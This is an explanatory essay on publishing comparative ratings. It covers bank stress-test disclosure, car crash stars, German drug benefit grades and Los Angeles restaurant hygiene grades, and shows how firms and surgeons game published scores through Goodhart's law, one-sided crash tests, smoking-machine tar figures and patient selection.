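Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, argue that the results give outsiders information about banks that they could not get elsewhere. Investors can then charge risky banks more for funds, and supervisors can step in earlier. During the financial crisis, many investors fled from all banks because they could not tell which were solvent.

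They also identify four costs, including the loss of risk sharing between banks, as in the ten-bank example. Managers may also take short-sighted decisions to pass. Disclosure may discourage traders from doing their own research, which would leave supervisors with less to learn from market prices.

The remaining drawback is the risk of a run. Suppose a bank has assets that will be worth 100 if it keeps them, but only 70 if it has to sell them all now. It owes depositors 90, so it is solvent. If depositors withdraw 20, the bank has to sell assets that would have been worth 28.6 if kept, which leaves 71.4 to cover the remaining 70. If they withdraw 30, it has to sell 42.9 and has only 57.1 left to cover 60, so the withdrawals have made it insolvent.

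A depositor in this position has to guess what the others will do. Everyone can see a published result, so it affects that guess even if it contains little news about the bank. Goldstein and Sapra warn that people may therefore give public information too much weight and their own knowledge too little. A ranking could make this worse, because some bank must come last even when all of them are safe. Deposit insurance only reduces the danger, since many companies deposit far more than it covers.

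Goldstein and Sapra still favour disclosure overall, because it makes the financial system more stable. Most of its drawbacks come from publishing detailed results for individual banks. Publishing only the total for all banks would avoid most of these drawbacks, but investors in 2009 could not have learned from it which banks to trust.

### What share prices show

If publishing stress test results often caused panics, share prices should show it. But the average change in price can be small even when individual prices move a lot. If shares in half the banks rose by 2% and shares in the other half fell by 2%, the average change would be zero, although investors had changed their minds about every bank.

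*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, New York Fed Staff Report 744, 2015) deals with this problem by measuring the size of each bank's price movement regardless of direction. Prices moved more than usual when the Fed published results, and investors traded more shares. The effects seemed to be larger for riskier banks and those with more debt. So investors were learning something about individual banks. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner also found no evidence that the tests had reduced private research, which is some reassurance about one of the drawbacks that Goldstein and Sapra identify.

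Share prices are an imperfect guide to safety, though. A good result allows a bank to pay more to its shareholders, who may welcome the money even if it leaves the bank with less capital. After the 2026 test, large banks' dividends and buybacks broke the record set in 2019, 鲍 reports. The US results since 2009 have also been mostly good news. They show that a regulator can publish detailed figures about banks that are fairly strong or backed by a government promise without causing a run. They are little evidence of what would happen if, in the middle of a crisis with nobody ready to help, the Fed announced that five large banks were short of capital.

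### Which other products can suffer a run

A product is at risk of a run when it gets worse because other people stop using it. Bank deposits and shares in a money market fund both have this problem, since the fund may have to sell investments at a loss to repay investors who leave. Life insurers can face a slower version if many customers cash in their policies at once. A hospital or school with a poor ranking may lose money and good staff and then deteriorate, but this usually takes years, which gives the authorities time to respond.

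If half of a drug's patients lose confidence in it and switch to a rival, the rest get the same benefit as before. The manufacturer might eventually stop making the drug, but patients who leave early gain no advantage over those who stay, so nobody has a reason to rush. The same is true of a car or a refrigerator. An AI model's answers don't get worse when its customers leave, although its developer may have less money to improve it.

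Fear of runs therefore gives drug regulators no good reason to withhold comparisons. It doesn't explain the missing league table for banks either, because anyone could make one from the scores the Fed already publishes. A better explanation is that the Fed would have to choose between very different rankings, such as one that puts DB USA third and another that puts it last.

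## Where governments do publish comparisons, and what they achieve

The Federal Reserve has comparable figures for 32 banks but no duty to say which bank is best. Some public bodies have a duty to compare. US law requires the government to help car buyers choose between models, and German law requires a committee to decide whether a new drug is better than existing treatment. Los Angeles County grades its restaurants for hygiene. Each comparison has a legal mandate separate from permission to sell, uses a common test or measure, and serves someone who needs the result to buy or pay.

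### How a car earns its stars

The duty to compare cars comes from a 1972 Act. The U.S. Code's *Consumer Information* (2021) now requires the Secretary of Transportation to publish information on how safe cars are, how easily they are damaged, and how hard they are to repair, in a form that "allows comparison" among makes and models.

NHTSA's ratings are separate from its minimum safety standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) explains that NHTSA checks only a limited number of cars. For the ratings, NHTSA buys cars from dealers and pays contractors to crash them. At the time of GAO's review, both programmes used the same frontal and side tests, but the ratings tests were 5 miles per hour faster to make differences between cars easier to see. A car could not fail a ratings test because there was no minimum score.

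These comparisons cost little compared with drug trials. In fiscal year 2004, NHTSA ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million, about 6% of the estimated cost of the 4,520-patient trial described earlier. Ratings covered about 85% of new vehicles sold, partly because NHTSA carries a rating over to the next year if the vehicle's design has not changed much.

NHTSA ran its first ratings tests in 1978 and at first published the dummies' injury scores as plain numbers. It introduced stars after congressional committees asked for clearer information in the early 1990s. To rate a frontal crash, it measured the forces on each dummy's head and chest, converted them into probabilities of serious injury, and combined the two:

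chance of serious injury = 1 − (1 − chance of head injury) × (1 − chance of chest injury)

A car with a 4% chance of head injury and an 8% chance of chest injury had a combined chance of 11.7%. Five stars meant 10% or less and four stars meant 11% to 20%, so the car got four stars. If its maker cut the chance of chest injury to 6%, the combined chance fell to 9.8% and the car got five stars.

Since the 2011 model year, cars have also had an overall rating. According to NHTSA's statement about the New Car Assessment Program's highest rating, the overall rating combines one frontal test, two side tests and an assessment of rollover risk. The agency divides each risk by 15%, roughly the average for cars when it designed the system, then weights the frontal result by 5/12, the side result by 4/12 and the rollover result by 3/12. A total below about 0.67 earns five stars, and one from there up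 to 1 earns four. The table applies this formula to three imaginary cars.

| Car | Frontal risk | Side risk | Rollover risk | Weighted score | Overall stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 6% | 12% | 0.58 | 5 |
| B | 6% | 6% | 21% | 0.65 | 5 |
| C | 9% | 12% | 18% | 0.82 | 4 |

Car B is the most likely of the three to roll over but still gets five stars because it does well in the other tests. It would get four if rollovers counted for more. NHTSA has chosen how to weight the tests, the kind of choice the Federal Reserve avoids, but it also publishes the separate ratings for buyers who would weight them differently.

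Results from the same test cannot always be compared. The frontal crash test is equivalent to a collision between two identical cars, so GAO warns that its results are comparable only between vehicles of the same class whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds. If a small car with five stars collides with a large car with four, the small car may protect its driver much less than the large one does.

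NHTSA also does not name a safest car. In 2018 Tesla used the agency's data to announce that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had tested. NHTSA replied that it does not distinguish between cars with five stars, so none of them is the "safest".

### Did the ratings make cars safer?

Average ratings rose after the programme began, and by 2004 most vehicles NHTSA tested had four or five stars. GAO concluded that the programme had encouraged manufacturers to build safer cars. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) goes further and credits the published results with finally making manufacturers compete on safety.

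Neither source separates the effect of the ratings from other causes. GAO looked at the trend in ratings and interviewed experts, but had no comparison group of unrated cars. Insurers were also putting pressure on manufacturers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the insurance industry published injury claims and death rates for each model and had begun to release its own crash-test results.

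Deaths on US roads fell 15% between 1993 and 2003, from 1.75 to 1.48 per 100 million miles travelled. The Department of Transportation attributed the decline partly to the ratings, but also to seat belts, less drunk driving and the minimum standards. The national death rate can't show how much each contributed.

The evidence that test results are relevant to real crashes is better. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), the NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane studied collisions between cars with good scores and cars with poor ones. After allowing for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, he found that the driver of the better-scoring car was 20% to 25% less likely to die. Comparing two drivers in the same crash removes many differences in speed and road conditions. In Europe, Lie and Tingvall's *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate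 with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002) found that, for serious and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

Both studies suggest that a buyer who follows the ratings will get a safer car. They do not show that publishing the ratings led manufacturers to improve their designs, which might have improved anyway. NHTSA's side-impact ratings offer a possible test, because the agency began rating cars in the 1997 model year but did not rate light trucks, vans and SUVs until 1999. If side protection improved faster in cars during those two years, after allowing for earlier trends, the ratings would be a likely reason.

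The effect on sales is also uncertain. NHTSA's ratings website had about 4.3 million visits in 2004, but GAO did not measure whether the ratings changed which cars visitors bought. Manufacturers might respond to them even if few buyers did, because a one-star rating is bad publicity.

Any incentive the ratings provide weakens as cars reach the top of the scale. By 2005 GAO thought manufacturers had little reason to improve further and buyers could learn little from the stars. The Consumer Federation of America calls this "starflation". The remedy is to make the tests harder, but that takes time. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of an official notice, reports that NHTSA proposed in August to delay a revised overall rating by two years. NHTSA also proposed to stop using a driving manoeuvre in its rollover ratings, which would then depend only on how top-heavy a vehicle is. Little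 information would be lost, since GAO found that the manoeuvre could change a rating by no more than half a star.

### Comparing drugs in order to set a price

The body that pays for drugs is usually the one that needs to compare them. If an existing drug costs €1,000 a year and a new one costs €10,000, an insurer cannot tell from the new drug's approval what the extra €9,000 will buy. Health technology assessment, which compares a treatment with existing ones to inform payment and use, is meant to provide that information. The FDA does not set or negotiate prices, so it has less need for such comparisons.

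Germany has assessed most new drugs in this way since 2011. The manufacturer submits its evidence when it launches the drug, after approval. Usually, the institute IQWiG reviews the evidence within three months and the Federal Joint Committee reaches a decision three months later. The committee's voting members include representatives of the public health insurers, doctors and hospitals. The committee compares the drug with an appropriate existing treatment, and can find that the added benefit is major, considerable, minor or impossible to quantify. It can also find no proven added benefit, or less benefit than the existing treatment offers.

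These grades take account of statistical uncertainty. For deaths, IQWiG's handbook, *General Methods*, uses the relative risk, which is the death rate with the new drug divided by the rate with the existing one. The recommended grade depends on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is the least favourable result that is still plausible. The grade is major if the upper end is below 0.85, considerable if it is below 0.95 and minor if it is below 1. The table shows three imaginary trials that all found a 25% reduction in deaths.

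| Trial | Relative risk | 95% interval | Extent of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.84 | Major |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.94 | Considerable |
| Small | 0.75 | 0.53 to 1.06 | Not proven |

A ranking by estimated benefit would have ranked the three drugs equally. The German method gives the manufacturer a reason to run a larger trial. But the committee also weighs symptoms, quality of life and side effects, and does not have to follow IQWiG's advice.

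The grades still do not rank new drugs against each other. Two drugs with a "considerable" benefit may have had different comparators, and one comparator may have been much better than the other. The committee can also give the same drug different grades for different groups of patients, which would have suited the pneumonia drug atovaquone.

Many new drugs have not earned a positive grade. In *New drugs: where did we go wrong and what can we do better?* (2019), Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser of IQWiG counted the results of the institute's assessments from 2011 to 2017. Of 216 drugs, 54 (25%) had a major or considerable added benefit, and 35 (16%) had a benefit that was minor or impossible to quantify. For 125 (58%), the evidence did not prove any added benefit. In many of these cases the manufacturer had no suitable comparison to submit, so the drug may still have been better than older ones.

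The grade affects the price that insurers and the manufacturer negotiate after the committee's decision. A drug with no proven added benefit generally can't cost more than the existing treatment. A manufacturer that dislikes the result can withdraw the drug from Germany, as Novartis did with the diabetes drug vildagliptin in 2014. The law presumes that drugs for rare diseases have an added benefit until their annual sales pass €30 million.

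The German system has not clearly led companies to run better comparative trials. Glaus and colleagues found that the share of drug uses with an appropriate comparison halved while the rules were in force, though it might have fallen further without them. Companies design their main trials for the whole world and may not be willing to change them for one country's insurers.

The European Union is trying to create a larger audience for comparative evidence. Since January 2025, cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, have gone through a joint clinical assessment for all member states. Drugs for rare diseases will follow in 2028 and other new drugs in 2030. National authorities first say which patients, comparators and outcomes matter to them. The manufacturer submits its evidence while the European Medicines Agency is still considering approval, and the joint report is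 due within 30 days of approval.

The joint report describes how the drug performed against each comparator and how certain the results are, but it is not allowed to say how much value the drug adds overall. Although the institution was set up to compare drugs, it leaves that judgement to each country, which must consider the report but reaches its own conclusion and negotiates its own price. Approval usually takes about a year, so there has been little time to see whether the joint reports lead to better trials or more consistent national decisions.

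### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades make it possible to study what happens when the public gets a grade for something inspectors were already measuring. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had long scored restaurants out of 100. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county's governing board voted for hygiene grades. From 16 January 1998, inspectors also issued a card with a letter grade after each inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90.

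In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used inspections, tax records and hospital admissions to study restaurant hygiene grade cards. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants earned about 5% more with an A than with a B, which suggests that diners were using the grades.

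Higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. To rule out a general change in how people used hospitals, they also looked at digestive disorders that don't come from food. Using a model, they estimated that the grades reduced food-related admissions by about 20%.

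They also compared compulsory with voluntary display. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make display compulsory, and until a city did so, its restaurants received a card but could choose whether to show it. The estimated fall in admissions was about the same in both cases. This fits Grossman and Milgrom's unravelling argument, but restaurants may simply have expected display to become compulsory soon.

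The result was very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited its finding on illness in 61% of the debates that later researchers examined.

### A salmonella outbreak in the data

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the hospital data while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They extended Jin and Leslie's admissions data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, which far outnumber admissions.

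The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, and investigators traced much of it to a single large egg ranch. Egg producers then introduced vaccination, testing and stricter safety rules. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no similar decline afterwards. Comparing Los Angeles with all the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

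Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in the two counties.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998. They found the same apparent benefit as in Los Angeles, although none of these other counties had changed its grading policy.

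They found a second problem in the model itself. A full comparison would be

effect = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere).

Food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, measured in logarithms, which are close to proportional changes. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere in the region. The estimated effect is therefore almost zero. But Jin and Leslie assumed in their model that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The model averaged a fall and a rise into a single change of −0.05, which made Los Angeles look unusual for both kinds of admission. With the same data, that model produced an apparent fall of about 24% in food-related admissions.

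When Ho and colleagues corrected the model but kept the rest of California as the comparison, the estimated fall for compulsory grades shrank from 27% to 18% and was still statistically significant. When they also included campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, the estimate shrank to about 10% and was no longer significant.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, stood by their finding that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline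 had begun in 1994. The model also detected an effect of the same size across the region in the first quarter of 1998, before most of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles could have been inspected and given a card. They add that if the grades had affected neighbouring counties, the original study's comparison would have been invalid.

The outbreak is the better explanation, but the grades may still have affected illness. Ho and colleagues wrote in an earlier version that the improved methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. In the corrected comparison with Southern California, the estimate for compulsory grades is zero with a standard error of 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% fewer admissions to 22% more. The grades might have prevented one in ten food-related admissions without producing a detectable effect in these data.

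Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, there is less reason to believe that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

### What buyers need in order to benefit

A comparison can protect buyers only if they see it before they buy. San Francisco already had hygiene scores for restaurants when researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show them on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that displaying the scores reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to need a second warning.

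Buyers also have to understand the result. *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings* (Kim and Martin, 2021) reports that little is known about what people conclude from official ratings. A diner might take a B to mean a restaurant is dirty, when it may have missed an A by one point. A car buyer might use frontal-crash stars to compare a small car with a large SUV, though the ratings are not comparable across those classes. Simple grades are easier to read than injury probabilities, but they leave out the warnings that would prevent such mistakes.

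Even buyers who understand a comparison must be able to act on it. Someone who sees a C in a restaurant window can usually eat elsewhere, but a patient may depend on a doctor's prescription and an insurer's list of approved drugs, and may have only one drug that suits them. This is another reason drug comparisons go mainly to the bodies that pay, which can refuse a high price on behalf of millions of patients. Comparisons also add less where buyers can learn from experience, so a restaurant grade is more useful to a tourist than to a regular customer. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), found that the share of repeat customers in an area affected restaurants' incentive to stay clean.

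Finally, the buyer has to be the person who would suffer the harm, as is true of a diner choosing a meal and mostly true of a driver choosing a car that protects its occupants. But a car's design can also endanger people outside it. Suppose a higher, heavier front end lowers the annual risk of death for a vehicle's occupants by 1 in 100,000 but adds 3 in 100,000 to the risk that it kills someone outside. A well-informed buyer who cares only about their own family will choose it, and total deaths will rise. More accurate occupant ratings would make that choice more likely.

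NHTSA has recently begun to report on how well cars protect pedestrians. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, from September 2026, lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers that met the new criteria. The tests fire dummy heads and legs at the bonnet, windscreen area and bumper. NHTSA (2024) had proposed to begin with a minimum threshold, although the European programme that supplied most of the methods gives comparative ratings. The agency planned to start with the 2026 model year but later postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

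Each car's page now shows whether it passed or failed on pedestrian protection, or whether its result is pending or its maker has not submitted one. Some buyers will care about pedestrians, and manufacturers may want to avoid a public fail. But buyers have less reason to choose a car for passing this test than for earning five stars for their own safety, because a safer bonnet protects pedestrians. The government will probably have to require pedestrian protection if it wants every new car to provide it.

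## How published scores are gamed

A published crash rating gives a car maker a reason to do well in the crash test, which is not quite the same as making a safe car. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Frankel and Kartik, 2019, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*). If cars that do well in a frontal crash have usually been well built all round, a buyer can treat a good frontal result as a sign of a well-built car. But once the result affects sales, a maker can strengthen the front alone, and the buyer can infer much less about the rest of the car.

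Most gaming is legal, though Goodhart's law also covers cheating. A firm that puts its effort into whatever the test measures breaks no rule and may be doing what the tester asked.

### Rewarding one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain the economics with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expect them to work harder. Critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the test. The supporters would be right if teaching were a single task, which is how economists had usually modelled work. When teaching involves several tasks, rewarding one also draws teachers' attention away from the others.

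Suppose a test measures basic skills perfectly and nobody can measure thinking skills. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for an extra hour spent on basic skills is then

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on basic skills, B₂ is the value of an hour on thinking skills, and d is how much of that time the teacher gives up for each extra hour on basic skills. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and d is one half, the best reward is 4. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces a full hour on thinking skills, the formula gives −2, so a school that can't penalise good results should offer no reward at all. But if teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, d is negative and the reward should be more than 10.

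In a more extreme example, a homeowner can easily see whether a builder finished on time, but not how carefully the builder worked. If careful work is essential and every hour can go to either speed or care, any bonus for speed leads the builder in the model to neglect care completely, so a fixed fee is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

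This result assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, a firm that fears lawsuits or cares about its customers may guard against a hazard that nobody tests. If the firm would ignore that hazard anyway, a regulator gains nothing by weakening the reward for guarding against the hazard that can be tested.

### Two hazards and one test

Suppose a firm has 10 units of effort to divide between two hazards, and the regulator tests only one of them. The product's protection is the sum of the square roots of the effort spent on each hazard, so each extra unit spent on a hazard helps less than the one before. An even split gives the most protection, √5 + √5, or about 4.5.

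If the product needs 6 units of spending on the tested hazard to pass, the firm spends 6 there and the remaining 4 on the untested hazard. If the regulator publishes a ranking instead, and the firm cares only about its place, it spends all 10 on the tested hazard. But the firm might also spend more in total if it is ranked. The last row of the table shows the case where it raises its budget to 25 and spends a fifth of that on the untested hazard.

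| Scheme | Tested hazard | Untested hazard | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Pass mark of 6 | 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Ranking, same budget | 10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Ranking, larger budget | 20 | 5 | 6.7 |

The ranking improves the product's test result but makes the product less safe if the budget stays the same. With the larger budget, the product is much safer than under the pass mark, though a smaller increase would also make it safer. If the firm always spends a fifth of its budget on the untested hazard, the product is safer under the ranking once the budget exceeds about 11 units. If the firm spends nothing on that hazard, the budget has to almost double, to about 20.

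### The side that nobody crashed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in its own crash tests. In 2012 it added a test in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. An impact so close to the corner misses most of the structure designed to absorb a frontal crash. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had by then changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles earned a good rating.

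IIHS then ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. One was also good on the passenger's side, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, was poor. The RAV4's maximum cabin intrusion was 13 inches greater than on the driver's side, and its door came open. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides, while others looked symmetrical but performed differently. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS crash tests*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) attribute the lower ratings mainly to greater intrusion.

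These tests don't show that passengers were worse off than before 2012. IIHS had no comparable results for older models, so makers may have done more for the driver's side without doing less for the passenger's. A car is also naturally stronger around the steering wheel and pedals. IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, since drivers sometimes travel alone.

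An older IIHS test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, provides better evidence that makers were responding to the choice of side. The RAV4 performed well in it on both sides. Many cars are designed for a global market, and testers crash the right side in countries where the driver sits on the right. Only IIHS was running the narrower test, so nobody had used it on the RAV4's weak side.

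### What the smoking machine measured

Car makers at least made the tested side of the car stronger. Cigarette ratings became misleading even about what they were supposed to measure, the tar and nicotine a smoker would inhale.

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told cigarette manufacturers that they could advertise tar and nicotine figures if they used a standard machine test. The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. The commission knew that people did not smoke like this, but it wanted figures that smokers could compare across brands. Most public health officials then believed that less tar meant less risk of lung cancer.

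The figures fell sharply over the following decades. But as the commission explained in the Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal, people who smoked low-tar cigarettes took bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they needed. Design changes made the problem worse. Many low-tar brands had tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air when the machine puffed, but smokers could block them with their fingers or lips.

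Suppose a smoking machine measures 12 milligrams of tar from one brand of cigarette and 6 from another. Someone who smokes the weaker brand in 50-millilitre puffs every 40 seconds draws about 2.1 times as much smoke as the machine did. If tar rises in proportion, they take in about 13 milligrams, which is more than the machine measured for the stronger brand, though a ranking by the official figures would put the weaker brand first as the lower in tar.

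In 1994 the FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to examine the test, and in 1997 it proposed changes. By 2001, a panel of experts had concluded that 50 years of changes to cigarettes had brought no apparent benefit to public health, but the FTC did not withdraw its guidance until November 2008. In its July 2008 proposal, quoted in SCOTUSblog's *A second blow to tobacco appeal*, the FTC admitted that the figures "do not provide a good basis for comparison among cigarettes". It also told manufacturers to stop using phrases such as "per FTC Method", which implied official approval.

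All four major US cigarette manufacturers opposed the withdrawal. They argued that a flawed common test was better than none, and Philip Morris warned that each company might start choosing its own method. The argument has some force when a test is merely imprecise, because its errors may affect all brands alike, but it is much weaker when smokers compensate most with the cigarettes that score best.

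### Surgeons and the patients they decline

A surgeon can improve a published death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier patients. Suppose 100 people could benefit from heart bypass surgery. For 90 of them, the operation carries a 2% risk of death. The other ten are sicker, with a 20% risk of death if they have the operation and a 35% risk if they don't. If a surgeon operates on everyone, the expected death rate is 3.8%. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the published rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 people rise from 3.8 to 5.3.

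The states that publish patient death rates adjust them for how ill the patients were. But doctors often know more about a patient than the state's data show, so they can still avoid patients whose real risk is greater than the adjustment allows for. Even with a fair adjustment, a surgeon with few patients may worry that one or two unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation.

New York began publishing death rates for bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in 1992. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared changes in these two states with changes elsewhere in the country from 1987 to 1994. They used records of nearly a million elderly bypass patients and about 1.8 million elderly people who had had a heart attack. People having a heart attack usually go straight to the nearest hospital, so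 doctors can't easily select these patients. If the health of bypass patients changed and that of heart attack patients did not, doctors were probably selecting whom to operate on.

The study found this pattern. Bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from about 9%. The results for deaths were less clear, as deaths rose significantly among sicker patients in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

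Teaching hospitals also took on more of the severely ill patients, which suggests that the reports led to patients being better matched to hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

The same data show how publishing scores can appear to work. Among patients who had a bypass, the share who died within a year fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other states. Earlier studies of New York had interpreted a similar fall as evidence of better surgery, but Dranove and colleagues attribute this one to healthier patients.

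Later studies disagree. In *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, Chen and Meinecke (2012) examined Pennsylvania in the early 1990s, when hospitals and surgeons already had a reason to select patients but patients could not yet see the reports. Better surgery or healthier patients should have reduced deaths among people who had a bypass. The reports reduced the death rate by only 0.05 percentage points, so Chen and Meinecke concluded that the reports had led to neither. This casts doubt on Dranove and colleagues' findings for Pennsylvania, but not for New York. The pressure on surgeons may have grown once the public could read the reports.

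Surgeons' own accounts support the idea that they select healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, in which New York surgeons said they would be less willing to perform a risky bypass than an equally risky operation on the aorta. Only the bypass would count in the published figures. The review finds modest improvements in some outcomes as well as signs that surgeons avoid high-risk patients. It did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so it can't establish how large either effect is.

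The effect may also depend on whether the report scores hospitals or surgeons. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, points out that publishing a hospital's death rate gives it a reason to assign each patient to the most suitable surgeon, while publishing a surgeon's death rate gives the surgeon a reason to avoid risky patients.

### Doing just enough to pass

In the two-hazard example, a pass mark did better than a ranking with the same budget because it gave the firm no reason to spend more than 6 units on the tested hazard. The drawback, as in Xiao's model, is that firms that could do better stop at the standard.

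Suppose five firms would make products scoring 65, 77, 79, 88 and 93 if there were no pass mark, and the regulator sets one at 80. The firms at 77 and 79 need only a few more points, so they have a strong incentive to gain them by whatever method is cheapest. The firm at 65 may give up. The firms at 88 and 93 could cut costs and still pass. Scores would then bunch just above 80. Similarly, when the government judged schools in England by how many pupils got at least a C in their exams at 16, many schools concentrated on pupils on the border between a D and a C.

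The top grade on a scale can have the same effect as a pass mark. By 2016, most models had earned a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test for more than a decade, and no vehicle had earned a lower one in over four years. A car that far exceeded the requirement got the same rating as the rest. NHTSA's star ratings had the same problem.

Firms can also exploit measurement error. Suppose a product's true score is 78 and the test has the same error as in the earlier example, 3 points either way. The product has about a 9% chance of scoring at least 80, the passing score, in a single test. If the firm can repeat the test five times and submit only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 38%. A regulator can prevent this by requiring firms to report every test, as US law requires full reports of a drug's trials.

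A very lenient pass mark leaves little reason to game it, but it also reveals little. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes a report in which the British heart surgeons' society stated only whether each surgeon met its standard, without giving individual death rates. The standard was a death rate within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. If the national rate was 2%, a surgeon with 200 operations would expect about 4 deaths but could have 11 and still meet the standard. Few surgeons would turn away a patient for fear of failing it. The Guardian then used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain and publish figures for individual surgeons.

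Gaming is harder to detect when the regulator publishes only whether a product passed. If the pass mark is 80, for example, only the regulator can see a suspicious cluster of scores at 80 and 81.

### Broader and less predictable tests

The simplest remedy is to test more hazards. IIHS introduced a passenger-side version of its corner test in 2017. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that the first cars rated did better overall than the vehicles in IIHS's earlier research. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, compared with one of seven in 2016. The two groups may have included different models, but the improvement is consistent with makers strengthening whichever side IIHS crashes.

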